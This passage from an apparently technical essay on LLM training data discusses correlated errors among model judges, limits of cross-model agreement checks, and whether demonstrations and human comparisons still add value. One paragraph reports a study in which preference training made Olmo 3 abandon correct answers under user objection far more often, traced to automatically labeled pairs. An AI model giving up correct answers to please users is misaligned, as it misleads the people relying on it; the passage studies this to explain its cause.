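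Using several models as judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for equally correlated errors gives the same number:

effective judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

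At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of the system comparisons they examined, one system appeared significantly better only if they ignored the judges' shared errors.

Better judges do not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models with the same developer or architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a type of judge built to make decisions rather than write text. The language model judges repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors, and the two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

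Researchers nevertheless often check one model's judgements against another's. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used GLM-5.2 to filter training examples and found that GPT-6 Sol agreed with it on 91% of a sample of 100. If the two models were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be right about 95% of the time. But 91% agreement is equally consistent with both being wrong together on 20% of the examples, in which case each would be right only about 75% of the time. The agreement does show that switching between these judges would change few decisions, which is the narrower question the check was meant to answer.

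Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure accuracy and find shared mistakes. Even a few human labels can be valuable, because people's errors are less likely to match the models'.

Preference pairs labeled without a judge can teach a model behavior that nobody intended. When a user objected to a correct answer, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned it 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterward. The sycophancy study traced most of the increase to pairs in which the large model's response was automatically preferred to the small model's. The large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Removing suspicious examples had little effect.

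### Evidence that the sources are becoming redundant

Broad pretraining may leave less for demonstrations to add. Further SFT on a strong Qwen model's responses harmed Olmo 3's reasoning model, and its developers took this as a sign that the model had little left to gain from imitation. But a change of teacher can bring new gains. The Nemotron developers found that reasoning scores levelled off after one pass over DeepSeek V4 Pro's solutions, whereas a later model kept improving over several passes through solutions by the newer Kimi K3. The two student models also differed in size, so the change of teacher may not fully explain the result.

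Sampling enough responses could in principle turn up ones like C without a demonstration. Nemotron 3.5 Super's main reinforcement learning stage used batches of 8,192 for 120 steps, or about a million responses. A one-in-a-million response would appear about once in the entire run, on a single prompt. We can only speculate about whether that success would carry over to other prompts, and the disputed results on what reinforcement learning can discover concern far less rare solutions.

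The argument based on annotators' ability has better support, since physicians' demonstrations now seem to add little on typical health questions. But this evidence covers only one group and one kind of task, and a stronger model's demonstrations could still help on those questions.

### Evidence that a difference remains

New facts provide the clearest evidence on the other side. The original model in the disaster experiment answered every question wrongly, so comparing its answers could at most have identified the least wrong one. Training on written material gave it the facts. A developer could also supply the right article with each question, which worked slightly better than any training. The same should apply to private knowledge, such as a company's internal procedures, but the experiment did not test this.

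Even very broad pretraining leaves gaps of this kind. When the Nemotron developers continued training on a mixture with 10% Indian-language text, scores on five tests in those languages rose by 5 to 10 points. The Indian-language text was ordinary text, not demonstrations, and much of it was machine-translated from English. This shows that another model can fill such a gap if it has the missing coverage.

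There is less evidence about conventions that no sample follows. The best example is still the case in which 500 comparisons between a model's ordinary outputs failed to convey a single author's style. The Nemotron 3 Ultra team trained its teacher for office work on a stronger model's complete attempts and observed that such tasks involve implicit professional conventions, but it did not isolate what the attempts taught. Unstated conventions may also explain some of the errors that rubric judges share, but the study of decision models could not separate them from other causes, such as similar training.

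People can also recognise qualities they cannot produce. In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, Lambert says that judging is generally far easier than generating, for models as well as people. The physicians' ratings support this for people in one field, but they do not show that human comparisons are still necessary, because a model judge might have made the same choices. To find out, a developer would need to train one policy on people's comparisons and another on a model's comparisons of the same pairs of responses, then have other people judge the results.
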